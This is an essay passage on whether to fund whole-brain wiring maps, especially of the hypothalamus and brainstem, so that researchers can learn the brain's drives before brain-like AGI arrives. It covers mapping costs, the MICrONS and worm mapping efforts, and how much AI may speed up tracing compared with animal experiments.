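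A wiring map may help reveal the brain's learning rules, because a finished network carries some traces of how it learned. Two neurons often share more than one synapse. Those synapses have received the same signals from the first neuron and belong to the same second neuron, so if learning depends only on how active the two cells are, the synapses should have grown to similar sizes. If their sizes differ a lot, the rule must involve something more local. A map can also show which distant cells send fibres to a given type of neuron, which would help a theorist who thinks each neuron gets its own teaching signal work out how that signal could reach it. In *From Pixels to Minds*, Jain and Lichtman (2026) expect that knowing the wiring behind learning rules could directly inform AI design. Viren Jain leads Google's connectomics team, so at least one large AI company already has people who could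 use that knowledge.

Experience so far favours Byrnes. The idea for Flourish came from MICrONS, a program that Vogelstein led for the American intelligence agencies. Its researchers recorded the activity of more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, then mapped over 500 million synapses in the same tissue. Neuroscientists have had these data since at least 2023, but nobody has yet extracted the cortical learning algorithm from them. A larger map might still succeed, but this result suggests that a map is mainly useful for testing existing theories.

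A harder problem for a funder is that a map of the whole brain includes the cortex. Marblestone and Payne would put the entire map online for any AI laboratory to search, and they promote the project partly by promising more efficient chips and graduates trained in brain-inspired AI. These benefits give Congress reasons to fund the map, but on Byrnes's view they are also drawbacks.

A funder could reduce these drawbacks by having the team trace the hypothalamus and brainstem first and the cortex last, even if it had to photograph the whole brain at the start. Researchers would then have the drive circuits a year or two before the rest. A pilot could also focus on the hypothalamus, which is only a few per cent of a mouse's brain, so 10 cubic millimetres could cover much of it. It would be harder to keep the cheaper mapping methods from Flourish, since E11 Bio publishes them. But Flourish plans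 to map cortex with its own money, so a public map would help it less than it would help researchers who study drives and lack such funding.

### From a map to a drive

A wiring map would leave out much of what matters in the hypothalamus. Leptin, for example, reaches the hunger neurons through the blood, so a map of every synapse on those neurons could still miss one of the main things that controls them. Many hypothalamic neurons also release small proteins that drift to cells the neurons don't touch. Jain and Lichtman note that such chemicals can change how a whole circuit works without visibly changing its structure. Byrnes would like maps to include these proteins and their receptors, and methods like E11 Bio's, which stain proteins in the tissue being mapped, make this more feasible.

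Research on the worm *C. elegans* shows that interpretation can take a long time even when mapping gets faster. Researchers needed a decade to map its roughly 300 neurons the first time. By 2021 another team could map eight worms in two years, a fortyfold increase in speed. Yet Jain and Lichtman say a grand synthesis of the worm's genes, wiring and behavior is still elusive.

Researchers can use a map to decide where to experiment. Yao's team found about 1,400 types of neuron in the mouse hypothalamus and extended amygdala. Suppose a laboratory needs two years, at half a million dollars a year, to find out what one type does by switching it on and off. It would then take 100 laboratories 28 years to study them all. A map costing $150 million would pay for itself if it let them skip 150 types, for instance because those types aren't connected to anything that detects other animals. These costs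 are invented, but the money would be better spent on experiments alone only if the map were nearly useless as a guide.

Marblestone and Payne's budget doesn't include the experiments, which would still have to be done. If Congress funded the project from the start of 2027, the final data would arrive at the end of 2031. Byrnes thinks superintelligent brain-like AGI might arrive as early as that year, and Flourish hopes for its breakthrough a few months before the data would be complete. If AGI arrives around 2050, as on Byrnes's later dates, researchers would have nearly two decades to use the maps. The project is therefore much more valuable if AGI comes late, and a funder who expects it by 2032 should probably spend the money on something else.

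Studies of mice and voles also can't show which drives are specific to people, and Byrnes would prefer human data. The human hypothalamus is about 4,000 cubic millimetres, the volume of eight whole mouse brains. At $30 million per mouse brain, mapping a human hypothalamus would cost around $240 million, less than half of what Flourish has raised. Nobody has shown that the methods work on blocks of human tissue that large. The barcodes also can't be used on a donated brain, because researchers have to put new genes into living neurons.

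### Whether AI will speed up both sides equally

AI has already made mapping much faster. McGovern Institute's *All the connections* (2025) reports that Sven Dorkenwald, who helped map the fly's brain, began as a student by tracing neurons by hand from image to image in part of a zebra finch's brain. AI tools now do most of that work. Jain and Lichtman describe programs that sort neurons into types by shape and connections, and expect future ones to predict what a circuit will do if someone silences part of it. Researchers could then try thousands of experiments in simulation and do only the most informative ones on animals.

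AI does not shorten the time a mouse takes to grow up or a virus takes to deliver a gene. Suppose a project on a social drive would take ten years without AI, with four years for tracing and analysis and six for imaging and work with animals. If AI makes the tracing and analysis ten times faster, the project takes 0.4 + 6 = 6.4 years. A project on cortical theory might also take ten years without AI, with nine years for designing and testing programs and one for waiting for a laboratory result. If AI makes the design and testing ten times faster, that project takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 years.

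The theorists' advantage depends on how they spend their nine years. If five of those years go to training runs that AI can't shorten, their project also takes 0.4 + 5 + 1 = 6.4 years, and AI helps both sides equally. Nobody seems to have measured how researchers on either side divide their time, and Jain and Lichtman don't compare the two. Theorists of the cortex have another advantage because AI research keeps giving them ideas to test. Jain and Lichtman, for example, suggest searching the cortex for wiring that could work like the attention mechanism in language models. Researchers who study the hypothalamus and brainstem have no similar supply of engineering ideas about how to compute a feeling such as shame.

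AI might also produce an understanding of these circuits that is of limited use for building a machine. Jain and Lichtman doubt that people can reduce evolved circuits to simple explanations by hand, and would count a circuit as understood if a model can predict and simulate it. A simulated vole hypothalamus might predict when a vole will defend its partner without anyone knowing the rule behind the behavior. Byrnes would need to know such rules, because he wants to edit them so that a machine has sympathy but not spite. The simulation would still help researchers look for the rule, since they could run any experiment on it within seconds.

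If AI does speed up analysis more than animal work, funders should pay for the slow experimental steps first. Better programs can later interpret stored brain tissue, images and recordings from living animals, but they can't make up for experiments that weren't started in time.
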